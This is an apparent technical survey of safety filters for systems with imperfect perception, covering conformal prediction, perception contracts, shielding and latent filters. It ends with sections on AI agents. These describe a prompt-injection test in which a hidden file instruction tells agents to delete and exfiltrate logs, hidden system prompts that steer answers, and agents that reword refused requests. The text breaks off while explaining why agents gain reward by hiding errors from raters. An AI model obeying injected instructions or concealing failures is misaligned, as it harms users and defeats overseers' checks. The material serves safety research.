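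Probabilistic bounds reduce the safety margin by accepting a small risk that the error will exceed it. Suppose the speedometer's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres a second. With an allowance of 2 metres a second, the error exceeds the allowance about once in 32,000 readings. Reducing the allowance to 1.5 shortens the braking distance at a reading of 20 from 48.4 to 46.2 metres, but the error then exceeds the allowance about once in 740 readings, roughly 40 times as often.

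The risk also accumulates over a run. If a filter relies on a 99.8 per cent confidence region, that region has a 0.2 per cent chance of missing the true state at each step. Adding these chances, as Wan and colleagues do, gives a bound of 100 per cent after 500 steps, or five seconds for a filter that runs 100 times a second. The real risk may be much lower because errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, but engineers would need a model of how the errors are related to show that.

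A better sensor reduces the margin without weakening the guarantee. If the speedometer is accurate to within 1 metre a second instead of 2, the worst-case braking distance at a reading of 20 falls from 48.4 to 44.1 metres. Engineers can also use Dean and colleagues' condition to work out how accurate a sensor needs to be. For a given safe set, it gives the largest error the filter can tolerate at each state, so engineers can improve the sensor where that limit is smallest. Dean and colleagues use the limit to decide where a camera-based estimator needs more training data.

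## Error bounds for learned perception

Most safety filters that work from an estimate need a bound on its error. Engineers can find this bound for a speedometer by testing it at known speeds. But many cars and robots use neural networks to estimate distances and positions from camera images, and nobody can give a comparable bound for such a network in advance.

### Why the network has no error bound

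To verify a program, engineers need a specification that defines the correct output for every input. A formula can specify a braking distance, but nobody can write a specification for finding pedestrians in an image. Chow and colleagues point out that engineers use machine learning for perception because they have no short, explicit description of the right answer. They have only examples, which don't determine what the network will do with a different kind of image.

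Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give an example from a flight simulator. They trained a network on 40,000 runway images, all showing clear mornings, to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In clear weather, the estimates were good enough to steer by. When they added rain 20 seconds into a run, the errors grew immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs.

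Most networks output a confidence score with each answer, but the same network calculates both, so the score can be high when the answer is wrong. In simulated drives in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025), a network twice labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rest of the car's software received no error message.

### Turning recorded errors into a bound

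*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that derives an error bound from a network's past errors. It requires no knowledge of how the network works. For a network that estimates the distance to a wall, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect calibration data, which are images that played no part in training, each with the true distance from a more accurate instrument.
2. Calculate the size of the network's error on each image.
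3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error with rank k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where N is the number of errors and α is the acceptable risk.

With 199 errors and a risk of 5 per cent, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the bound is the 190th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, a vehicle that needs to stay 3 metres from the wall must keep an estimated distance of at least 4.4 metres. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies this method to the perception errors of robots that follow a leader.

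The proof ranks the error on the next image together with the 199 recorded errors, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the others in advance, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It is within the bound whenever its rank is 190 or lower, which has probability 190/200, or 95 per cent. Ties can only raise this probability.

The proof assumes that the calibration errors and the new error are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Errors drawn independently from a fixed distribution satisfy this. The proof does not require Gaussian errors or limit the network's complexity.

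The guarantee is weaker than a worst-case bound in several ways:

- **It averages over conditions.** If one image in ten shows fog, the bound could cover 99 per cent of the errors in clear weather and only 59 per cent of those in fog, and still cover 95 per cent overall.
- **It does not limit the remaining errors.** The other 5 per cent could exceed the bound by a centimetre or by 50 metres.
- **It covers one new image.** A filter that runs ten times a second uses 600 images a minute.
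- **Small risks need a lot of data.** For a risk of one in a thousand, the formula requires at least 999 calibration errors. With fewer, k is larger than N, and the method gives no finite bound.

Engineers can extend the guarantee to a whole drive by recording only the largest error from each calibration drive. The 190th smallest of 199 such errors then bounds the error at every moment of a new drive with 95 per cent probability. This takes 199 drives instead of 199 images.

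The 95 per cent is also an average over calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a bound that is too small. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) allow for this by using a higher-ranked calibration error as the bound. With 1,000 runs and a target of 90 per cent, the standard formula gives the 901st smallest error. They use the 939th to be 95 per cent sure that the bound covers at least 90 per cent of new runs.

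### When the controller changes the data

Suppose a cautious driver collects the calibration data and never gets closer than 15 metres to the wall. The bound is 1.4 metres, so the filter lets the vehicle approach to an estimated 4.4 metres. At that distance the wall fills the image, and the network's errors may be much larger. The new errors are no longer exchangeable with the calibration errors, because the controller has brought the camera closer to the wall than it ever was during calibration.

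Collecting new data may not solve the problem, because each bound changes the vehicle's behaviour, which changes the errors that the bound has to cover. For example, if the errors near the wall give a bound of four metres, the filter will keep the vehicle seven metres away, where the errors are different again.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, because a change in the system's own controller causes it. The paper studies vehicles that share space, where the others react when one starts keeping a wider margin. It looks for a margin at which the shifting stops, so that the margin covers the errors that result from the behaviour it causes.

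Engineers who know how the mix of situations will change can reweight the calibration errors. If close-range images make up 10 per cent of the calibration data but 50 per cent of the images seen in use, each close-range error counts five times as much. This works if the mix changes but the errors at any given distance do not, and if the calibration data include some close-range images. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses reweighting to correct for a controller that designers have chosen using the data. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) instead divides the possible states into regions and calculates a bound for each, with an allowance for shifts within a region.

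Another method, adaptive conformal inference, widens the margin after an error exceeds it and narrows it while errors stay inside. In a short review of repairs, *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes the method as able to handle unknown shifts over time. But the method's guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, and the system has to learn the true value after each prediction. The method may therefore suit sales forecasting better than driving near a wall, where the first miss can cause a crash.

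Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the effect of the next change to the controller. They study errors in predicting how other road users or drones will move, not camera errors, but the circular problem is the same. Their rule requires

new margin ≥ measured bound + κ × (size of the change in the margin),

where κ limits how strongly the others can react to a change in the margin. In one simulation, a drone flew among five others, starting with a margin of eight metres. The first round of flights gave a measured bound of 1.31 metres. With κ = 0.6, the smallest permitted new margin was 3.82 metres, because 1.31 + 0.6 × (8 − 3.82) = 3.82. After five updates, the margin was down to about one metre.

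In this simulation, simpler methods were just as safe. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. The correction mattered more in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, where the pedestrian moved away from the car but the prediction did not account for this. The target was for the pedestrian to stay within the margin around the predicted path in 90 per cent of runs. When the researchers recalibrated after each round without the extra term, the actual share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had stopped changing. With the extra term, it stayed on target throughout.

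The guarantee now depends on κ and on starting with a safe margin. Engineers can estimate κ from data, but if the others react more strongly than the estimate allows, the margin can again be too small.

### Perception contracts

Conformal prediction gives a single number for a mix of conditions. A *perception contract* specifies which outputs the network may produce in each true state, under given conditions such as rain up to a certain intensity. For example, it might require the estimated distance to be within 10 per cent of the true distance.

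The contract has to meet two requirements. *Correctness* means that the controller keeps the system safe whenever the network's output is one that the contract permits. Engineers can prove this without analysing the network. *Conformance* means that the network's output is always one that the contract permits. For a large network, engineers can check this only by testing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applied this approach to aircraft that land using cameras.

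The contract defines which outputs are permitted for each true state, but on the road the car's controller has only the network's output. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract to find every state that could have produced that output, then control the car as though it were in the riskiest one. Under the 10 per cent contract, an estimate of 40 metres could come from any true distance between 36.4 and 44.4 metres, so the controller would act on 36.4.

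In their experiment, a simulated car had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. The researchers learned the reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs. They then tested 54 scenarios, combining three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the networks' uncorrected output. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and in those 33 the car took 2.8 per cent longer on average than with perfect perception.

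The proof implies that the correction should have worked in all 45. Miao and colleagues found from the logs that in each of the 12 failures, the true state had at some point been outside the set of states that were possible under the contract. On new test data, this set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller had none, possibly because each controller steers the car into different positions, so the camera records different images.

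### Detecting a fault while the car is moving

If nobody can guarantee that the network will stay within a limit, a separate program can check for signs that it has not. Yang and Wang wrote such a monitor for a network that detects pedestrians. It required any object labelled as a pedestrian within 30 metres to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the images while it is within that range. When glare hid a pedestrian from the network for 12 consecutive images, the monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking nearby had disappeared.

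The monitor was tested in 200 simulated drives. It raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary ones. The other 100 had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the network failed the requirement in 31 of them without any warning of its own. The monitor detected 29 of these failures.

The monitor missed only the two pedestrians with a confident wrong label. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. Engineers can apply this rule to recorded drives, where they know what each object was, but a monitor in a moving car cannot, because it would first need to identify the pedestrians correctly. The monitor is good at catching labels that are inconsistent over time, but it cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a correct answer.

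Stopping for every fault would make a car almost useless, since many faults do not matter, such as failing to detect a parked vehicle on another street. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to judge whether a fault makes the planned route dangerous and, if so, to suggest another route. The paper uses recorded traffic from Las Vegas and simulates faults, for example by deleting a vehicle from the scene. The network was about 90 per cent accurate, with 8.1 per cent false positives and 8.5 per cent false negatives, and could make 42 assessments a second. But it needs another monitor to report the fault first, including roughly where the missing vehicle is.

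### A fallback that does not need the camera

An alarm is useful only if the system can still respond safely, and a badly chosen response can do harm, as when the Cruise car pulled over. Sinha and colleagues therefore design the alarm and the fallback together.

At every step, their controller plans a course of action that uses the camera to carry out the task and a fallback that uses only simpler sensors. The fallback must bring the system to a *recovery set*, where it can stay safe without the camera. Both plans start with the same action, so the fallback is still available if the alarm sounds at the next step. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road and could land on either side but not on the road. It slowed down on the near side until the controller found a plan that would get it to the far side even if its vision failed on the way. When a controller planned the fallback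 only after the failure, the drone came down on the road.

For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback was to brake to a stop. The camera network counted as reliable while its errors were at most 1.3 metres in position and seven degrees in heading. To detect larger errors, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce images taken on clear mornings. This network reproduces unfamiliar images badly, so a poor reproduction suggests that the camera network may be wrong too.

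Conformal prediction determines how poor a reproduction should trigger the alarm. The calibration data are the second network's scores from 100 runs in varied weather, each recorded at the first moment when the position or heading error became too large. Only this moment matters, because the aircraft stops using the camera after an alarm, so the method does not need to account for how errors at successive moments depend on each other. The guarantee holds however poor the second network is, but a poor one causes more false alarms.

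The researchers then tested the system on 900 new runs. With a risk limit of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80 per cent of the runs that the alarm stopped, the aircraft would have failed without it. False alarms were close to zero on runs without a perception fault, even with a risk limit of 5 per cent. Calibration needed far less data than retraining the camera network for bad weather would have.

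The calibration and test runs used the same controller and the same mix of weather, which kept them exchangeable. If either changes, the guarantee weakens by an amount that Sinha and colleagues say nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions. Calibration also requires runs in which perception fails, at least nine for a 10 per cent risk limit and at least 999 for a limit of one in a thousand. Finally, the proof assumes that the simpler sensors are always exact, and the aircraft simulation was designed with an exact speed sensor.

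### Evidence that a small program can check

In certified control, a design by Chow and colleagues, the driving software has to support each action with signed sensor readings. The design relies on this evidence being much easier to check than to find. In their one-tenth-scale car, the software that filtered out snow and selected laser readings needed 2,231 lines of code, while the monitor that checked the selection needed 82.

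The researchers tested what happens when the larger program makes a mistake. They changed its settings so that it misclassified thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, as snow and discarded their readings. That left part of the lane with no readings to show it was clear. The monitor could detect this gap without recognising a branch, and it kept the car from driving on.

The smallest obstacle the monitor can rule out depends on the largest gap it accepts. One setting ruled out anything wider than 3.5 centimetres at 3.7 metres. At 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles an hour, it ruled out only obstacles wider than 90 centimetres, which includes a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter setting requires more readings and takes longer to check. Even then, a horizontal bar such as a car-park barrier can fit between two rows of laser beams.

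Camera images are harder to use as evidence, because a single pixel does not show that any part of the road is clear. For lane markings, the monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that they match bright edges in the signed image. On recorded drives, this check caught several errors by a widely used driver-assistance program. The check also rejected lanes whose markings had faded or were hidden behind other cars.

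Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane marking and might pass these checks, so Chow and colleagues added laser readings to check that the lines are on the ground. But the driving software calculates where the ground is, and the monitor has no evidence for that calculation. Its result therefore depends on the calculation being correct, and on the sensors, the brakes and steering, and the basic software that operates them working correctly. Someone must also justify, at design time, the claim that this kind of evidence shows the road is clear.

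### Filters that learn the state as well

All these methods assume that engineers can define the state. That is hard for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, where the danger is a spill and the state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet. A *latent-space safety filter* instead learns to describe the situation with hundreds of numbers calculated from the camera images. It also learns a model of how these numbers change with the robot's actions, and a function that serves as h. The only human input is labels marking which images show a failure.

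Earlier filters of this kind let the robot act freely until danger was close, then handed control to a separate safety policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, wanted to make smaller corrections, as an ordinary safety filter does. This requires a function that declines gradually as danger approaches, but training on "safe" and "failed" labels tends to produce one that drops suddenly at the boundary. They therefore penalised steep changes in the function during training. They also added actions from the robot's normal behaviour to the training data, because a function trained only on cautious actions is inaccurate for the actions it later has to evaluate.

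They tested the result on a real arm, with 20 attempts from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to a safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The gradual filter is clearly more useful than the switching one, but the evidence for its safety is 60 attempts without a spill. Even if these were a fair sample of all situations, the true spill rate could be as high as about 5 per cent.

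Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned description, the learned model and the approximations in training rule out formal safety guarantees. An error bound would also be hard to define here. Conformal prediction compares an estimate with a true value, and no instrument can measure the true value of the numbers in a learned description. Engineers could instead calibrate the filter by counting spills, but this would again require new attempts to resemble the old ones. The filter can also learn to prevent only failures that are visible in the images, because other failures can't be labeled.

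## When the hazard leaves no trace in the measurements

A robot that sees only colour images cannot learn to keep a pan from overheating if hot and cold pans look the same. More such images would not help, nor would a better bound on the errors in reading them. Control theorists have known since the 1960s how to test whether a set of sensors has this problem.

### A vehicle that measures only its speed

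Suppose a vehicle's state consists of its position and speed, and its only sensor measures speed. The sensor is accurate and nobody has tampered with it. A computer can add up the readings to work out how far the vehicle has travelled, but the readings are the same whether it started 50 metres from a wall or 100, so the system is not observable.

Engineers can tell that the speed readings don't reveal the position p without driving the vehicle. The reading gives v, and its rate of change gives the acceleration, which the computer already knows from its own commands. Neither depends on p. For any linear system with n state variables, where the state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu and the measurement is y = Cx, the general test stacks the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable exactly when the stack has rank n. Here n is 2, C is (0 1) and CA is (0 0), so the rank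 is only 1 and the system is not observable. It would pass the test with a sensor that measured position instead, because the computer could work out the speed from changes in position.

A weaker property, *detectability*, is often enough. A linear system is detectable if every part of the state that the sensors miss decays to zero on its own. Suppose no sensor measures the brakes' temperature, and the computer's initial estimate is 100 degrees too low. If the brakes lose half their excess heat every five minutes, the error halves at the same rate and is down to 25 degrees after ten minutes, provided the model of heating and cooling is right. An error in the vehicle's starting position never shrinks, so the vehicle is not even detectable.

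In practice the position error grows. If the speed sensor has a constant bias of 0.1 metres a second, the computed position drifts by six metres a minute. Schiaparelli's uncorrected attitude estimate was calculated in a similar way, by adding up measured rotation rates over time.

A better filter cannot solve this, because every filter calculates its estimate from the readings. If two starting positions 50 metres apart produce the same readings, they also produce the same estimate, which must be at least 25 metres wrong in one case. A satellite receiver accurate to only five metres would limit the error to that amount. It would also reveal the bias, because after ten minutes the position calculated from the summed speeds would differ from the satellite position by about 60 metres.

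### Probabilities for every possible state

When the sensors cannot determine the state, a monitor can keep a probability for each possible state. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each state is to produce each observation. It usually also includes a reward for the agent to maximise. The monitor's *belief state* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the states, given all its observations and actions so far. A Kalman filter's belief state is a bell curve, described by the filter's estimate and variance.

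Suppose the road ahead is icy with a probability of 10 per cent. A thermometer reads below freezing on 90 per cent of icy roads and 30 per cent of dry ones. If it reads below freezing now, the probability of ice becomes

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

Until the driver brakes, the wheel sensor gives the same readings on icy and dry roads, so even a thousand readings leave the probability of ice at 25 per cent. Suppose a light tap on the brakes makes the wheels slip on 80 per cent of icy roads and 2 per cent of dry ones. The probability of ice then rises to 93 per cent if the wheels slip and falls to about 6 per cent if they don't.

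### Safe in every state the history permits

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter approach that needs no probabilities. Its *shield*, the usual name for a safety filter in systems with discrete states and actions, keeps a list of every state the system could be in given the history. After each action and observation, it updates the list to the states that could have followed from the previous ones and produced that observation. It allows an action only if, whatever the next observation is, some strategy can still avoid danger from every state on the updated list.

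The shield's model must include every transition that can happen, because a missing one can break the guarantee. If the aim is only to avoid danger, extra transitions make the shield more cautious but leave it sound.

The researchers tested the shield on six simulated grid tasks, in which an agent learned by trial and error. The agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield did not make it safe, because the list describes where the agent may be but not where an action may lead.

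The rule can also forbid every action. Suppose a car in thick fog has stopped either on a level crossing or just in front of it, a train is coming, and a lorry close behind prevents the car from reversing. Staying is deadly if the car is on the crossing, and driving forward is deadly if it is in front of it. The driver could choose a safe action if they knew where the car was, but neither action is safe in both positions. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that a shield that only avoids danger may block every action. Their shield also requires the goal to stay reachable, which keeps the agent out of such dead ends if it starts in a position from which the task can be done safely.

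Learned perception makes the problem worse. A neural network that estimates position from camera images may occasionally report almost any position, and the list keeps every state that could have produced the report, however unlikely. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) found that in a simulated aircraft-taxiing task, no list of possible states was safe by this standard, so the shield was unusable.

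Their alternative allows an action if it is safe with at least a chosen probability, under every belief that the data permit. They estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state, with a confidence interval for each rate. In their worked example, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible updated probability of state 1 is

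0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54.

An action that is safe only in state 1 passes if the threshold is 0.5 and fails if it is 0.6. Carr and colleagues' shield would block it in either case, because state 2 is still possible.

This method also avoids one weakness of conformal prediction, because a new controller may bring the camera into different positions but does not change how often the network errs in each one. New weather can change those error rates, though, and the guarantee holds only while they stay within their intervals. The calculation is also too slow for the largest of the four test problems. A faster version based on sampling can handle larger problems but does not provide the guarantee.

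### Actions that gather information

The driver in the fog could open the window and listen before choosing. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent has to reach a door while a faster robot pursues it. The agent can see only two squares around itself, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield forbade moving south or east, and the agent scanned, which ruled out some of the possible states.

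In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) argue that such behaviour follows from the task. A robot that is too unsure of its position can neither guarantee its safety nor confirm that it has reached its goal, so it has to reduce the uncertainty first. They tested this on a space robotics platform, where a robot started in an unknown position and located itself on a map by detecting when it bumped into walls.

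Their controller has one component for reaching the goal, another for gathering information and a safety filter that checks the result. A separate information-gathering component makes sense because a filter that changes the proposed action as little as possible will not scan or tap the brakes unless another component proposes it. The filter also has to allow the test. If tapping the brakes is itself dangerous on ice, the vehicle may have no safe way to find out whether the road is icy.

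### A robot that learns a state without the hazard in it

In a POMDP, a person chooses which facts the state includes. If ice on the road is one of them, the monitor can represent uncertainty about whether the road is icy. A latent safety filter learns its state representation from sensor data, so the representation may omit a fact that never shows up in the data. The filter then doesn't represent any uncertainty about that fact.

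*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests this on a robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With colour and infrared cameras, it did so in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it failed to lift the pan in 85 per cent of them.

The usual accuracy figures barely showed the problem. A simple classifier could tell overheated wax from safe wax with 87 per cent accuracy using the colour images, against 97 per cent using infrared. But most of the images showed safe wax, so a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". The researchers therefore also estimated that colour images removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty about overheating, and infrared images about 80 per cent.

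In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera shows a spill clearly once it happens, but it cannot show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once. The colour images removed 96 per cent of the uncertainty about whether a failure was *currently* happening, so measuring only that would have missed the problem.

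For each task, Kim and colleagues tried a remedy that needed only the colour camera during use. For the wax, they trained the model to predict infrared images as well as colour ones. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than with a real infrared camera. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the colour images still showed little about how hot the wax was.

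For the rice, they used conformal prediction to choose how low the predicted risk had to be before the arm could pour, aiming for spills in at most about 12 per cent of trials with a full bottle. The arm spilled rice in 14 per cent of those trials, with or without the touch sensor. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the arm went ahead in 60 per cent of trials with the touch sensor but only 18 per cent without it. Calibration had made the colour-only filter about as safe as the one with touch, but it also made the filter refuse most harmless movements.

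Training can also discard the hazard. These models learn mainly by predicting their own next description of the state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a result that a model can make these predictions perfectly even if its description leaves out every unstable part of the system, where small deviations grow. The system would then not be detectable to a filter that relies on this description, and a proof about the description would not carry over to the real machine.

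### A certificate for AI agents that use tools

An AI agent's transcript contains every prompt, command and reply so far, and no engineer can list all the transcripts an agent might produce. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces each transcript to a few yes-or-no facts, called *predicates*. Its main test uses a simulated file system, where the predicates record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has received confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive command. The agent can read, write, delete, send, change permissions, or halt and hand control to a person.

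The predicates define a small number of states, and a filter lists which actions the agent may take in each. The aim is to bound the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm within T steps. The calculation has three parts:

1. Engineers list the possible outcomes of each action in each state. They do not need to know the probabilities.
2. They count how often each outcome occurred in logs of past runs, and calculate how far the true probabilities could be from these frequencies. With n observations and k possible outcomes, the differences add up to at most √((2/n) × ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)), where R is the number of state–action pairs and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails for any of them. With 4,000 observations, two outcomes, 100 pairs and a δ of 5 per cent, each probability could be off by about 3.2 percentage points. If the logs contain too few observations of an action,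 the calculation allows any probabilities for the listed outcomes.
3. They work backwards from the end of the task. The risk with k steps left is the highest that any permitted action could produce, under the worst probabilities that the logs allow:

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions and allowed probabilities q of Σ q(s′)V_{k−1}(s′).

V is 1 in every harmful state and 0 after a halt. The formula uses the worst permitted action at every step, so the result holds for every controller behind the filter, including an adversarial one. A company can therefore replace its language model without repeating the calculation.

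A filter that allows only halting always meets the risk limit, but Baheri and Wei call it "safe and useless". Their algorithm starts by allowing every action, then forbids one at a time until the bound is low enough, preferring to forbid actions the task does not need.

They first checked the method on a small grid where they could calculate the true risk. For one filter, the certified bound was 7.2 per cent and the true worst case was 0.9 per cent. They then built 200 more filters from fresh sets of logs, and the true risk stayed within the bound every time.

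In the file system, the logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and let an adversary choose the actions:

| Filter | Certified risk | Harm by the adversary | State–action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in: treats logged frequencies as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0, for that agent | 100% | 0% |
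| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The plug-in filter applies certainty equivalence to probabilities. The dangerous outcomes never appeared in the logs, so the filter gave them a probability of zero, certified zero risk and blocked no actions. Baheri and Wei's filter assumed the worst case for the same missing data and blocked the few actions that could lead to harm.

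They then put Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters behind their filter without rebuilding it, running each model at two settings of randomness. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the share of harmful runs ranged from zero, for the scripted agent that had produced the logs, to 84.7 per cent. With it, none of the seven controllers (the scripted agent and the six model configurations) caused harm in 150 runs each, or 1,050 in total, so the average rate of harm is below 0.29 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

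The filter did not always make the agents less useful. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 runs that contained it. The filter stopped all 31 attacks, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 per cent. For the 3-billion-parameter model at its less random setting, the filter raised the success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. This model tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the filter blocked the change and prompted the model again, it got the confirmation.

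These models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers designed the file system themselves. The theorem also applies to stronger models, as long as its assumptions hold. But stronger models may be more likely to find ways of doing harm that the predicates do not record, such as writing a script that another program later runs.

### What the predicates leave out

The certificate assumes that the predicates and the chosen action contain everything in the transcript that helps predict the next state (the *Markov property*). If the engineers leave out the confirmation predicate, the filter assigns the same state to an agent that has confirmation and one that does not, even though the same command can have different consequences for them.

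Baheri and Wei tested for such omissions by checking whether the outcome of an action also depended on the *previous* state. With all the predicates included, none of the 15 state–action pairs with enough data failed. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, four of seven failed.

The test detected the missing predicate, but three of the seven pairs still passed. It also covers only situations that appear in the logs, and it looks back only one step, so it could miss the effect of something the agent read five steps earlier. Looking further back requires more data. When the researchers also took the previous action into account, only two of the seven pairs failed. They conclude that the test can refute a set of predicates but can never certify one.

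If engineers can limit how much the missing history matters, they can add it to the risk. Let η be the largest total difference in outcome probabilities between two histories with the same predicates and action. The risk bound then rises by at most

Tη/2.

With 10 steps and η = 0.02, that adds 0.10, which is twice the risk limit of 0.05 in the file-system test. The largest difference measured in that test was 0.08, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.20. The logs therefore gave no evidence of a hidden dependence, but they could not rule out an η larger than 0.02.

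The certificate also assumes that each predicate's value is correct. A program can measure whether an action was confirmed by checking the file system for a signed approval. If it instead marks the action as confirmed because the agent wrote that the user had agreed, the predicate is a self-report, and the certificate is only as reliable as the agent's statement.

Some facts, such as whether an email contains personal data, take judgment to establish. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that rely on a fallible judge for this. Suppose a gate's only information is that the agent is trying to send an email, without the text or recipient. It can do no better than block at random, so to stop 95 per cent of the emails with personal data, it must also block 95 per cent of the harmless ones. Ray proves that, for any given information, each rate of misses has a lowest possible rate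 of false blocks, which no rule or combination of judges using the same information can beat. As with the vehicle, doing better requires different information, such as the text of the email.

Ray's limit assumes that blocking an action does not affect what the agent proposes next. An agent that rewords a refused request breaks this assumption, and error rates measured without the gate may then poorly predict how well the gate works.

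### Whether a language model's output reveals its state

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies observability to language models. It defines the state as the fixed-length window of text the model is working from. Each new word enters the window and pushes out the oldest. A user who sees all of the model's output therefore knows the whole state once the model has written enough to fill the window, or from the start if the user also knows the original prompt.

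This stops being true if part of the text is hidden. Developers often give a model a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user does not see. Liu, Soatto and colleagues tried 100 hidden prompts, each a single word or part of a word, and compared the resulting text. The largest group of prompts that produced identical text contained 35 per cent of them with GPT-2 and 20 per cent with LLaMA-2-7B. When they instead gave the models a hidden memory that changed at each step, up to 80 per cent of its possible settings were indistinguishable with GPT-2 and up to 30 per cent with LLaMA-2-7B.

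A user can learn more about a hidden prompt by asking better questions, as a driver can learn about the road by tapping the brakes. The researchers used optimisation to find the user prompt that best separated 1,000 hidden prompts in GPT-2. This shrank the largest indistinguishable group to 1 per cent of the hidden prompts, or about ten that the user still could not tell apart.

Another hidden prompt did harm only later in the answer. When a user asked LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous, the answer began with the same words as it did with a harmless hidden prompt, then directed the user to a website. Finding such a prompt took less than ten minutes on old consumer graphics cards.

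GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 date from 2019 and 2023, so these percentages are no guide to current models, but the difficulty does not depend on the model's age. If two hidden prompts produce the same output for the whole length of a test, the test cannot distinguish them, even if the outputs differ one word later. This limits anyone who sees only the output, such as a user, an outside auditor or a person rating answers. The company that runs the model can avoid this limit by recording the hidden prompt and memory and giving them to the monitor.

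Another option is to examine the model's internal calculations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a proof that, under mild conditions, two different input texts never produce the same sequence of internal values in a model's last layer. Someone with these values and the model's parameters can therefore in principle recover the text, including a hidden prompt, but they still would not know what the model will do with it.

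Liu, Soatto and colleagues prove that a model passing lists of numbers back to itself, instead of words, can be unobservable even without a hidden prompt.

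## Training AI on feedback from people who see only part of what it does

Training on human feedback can reinforce behaviour that people rate highly by mistake, as with the agent that falsely reported passing its tests. If raters see only part of what an agent does, it can earn a better rating by hiding a failure than by showing it. The agent then has an incentive to mislead the raters, even if nobody intended this.

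### Why hiding an error can earn a better rating

Suppose an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. A successful installation leaves the log silent, and a failed one adds an error message unless the agent suppresses it. The rater thinks a silent log means success with a probability of 0.8. If success is worth 10 and failure −5, a silent log looks worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7,

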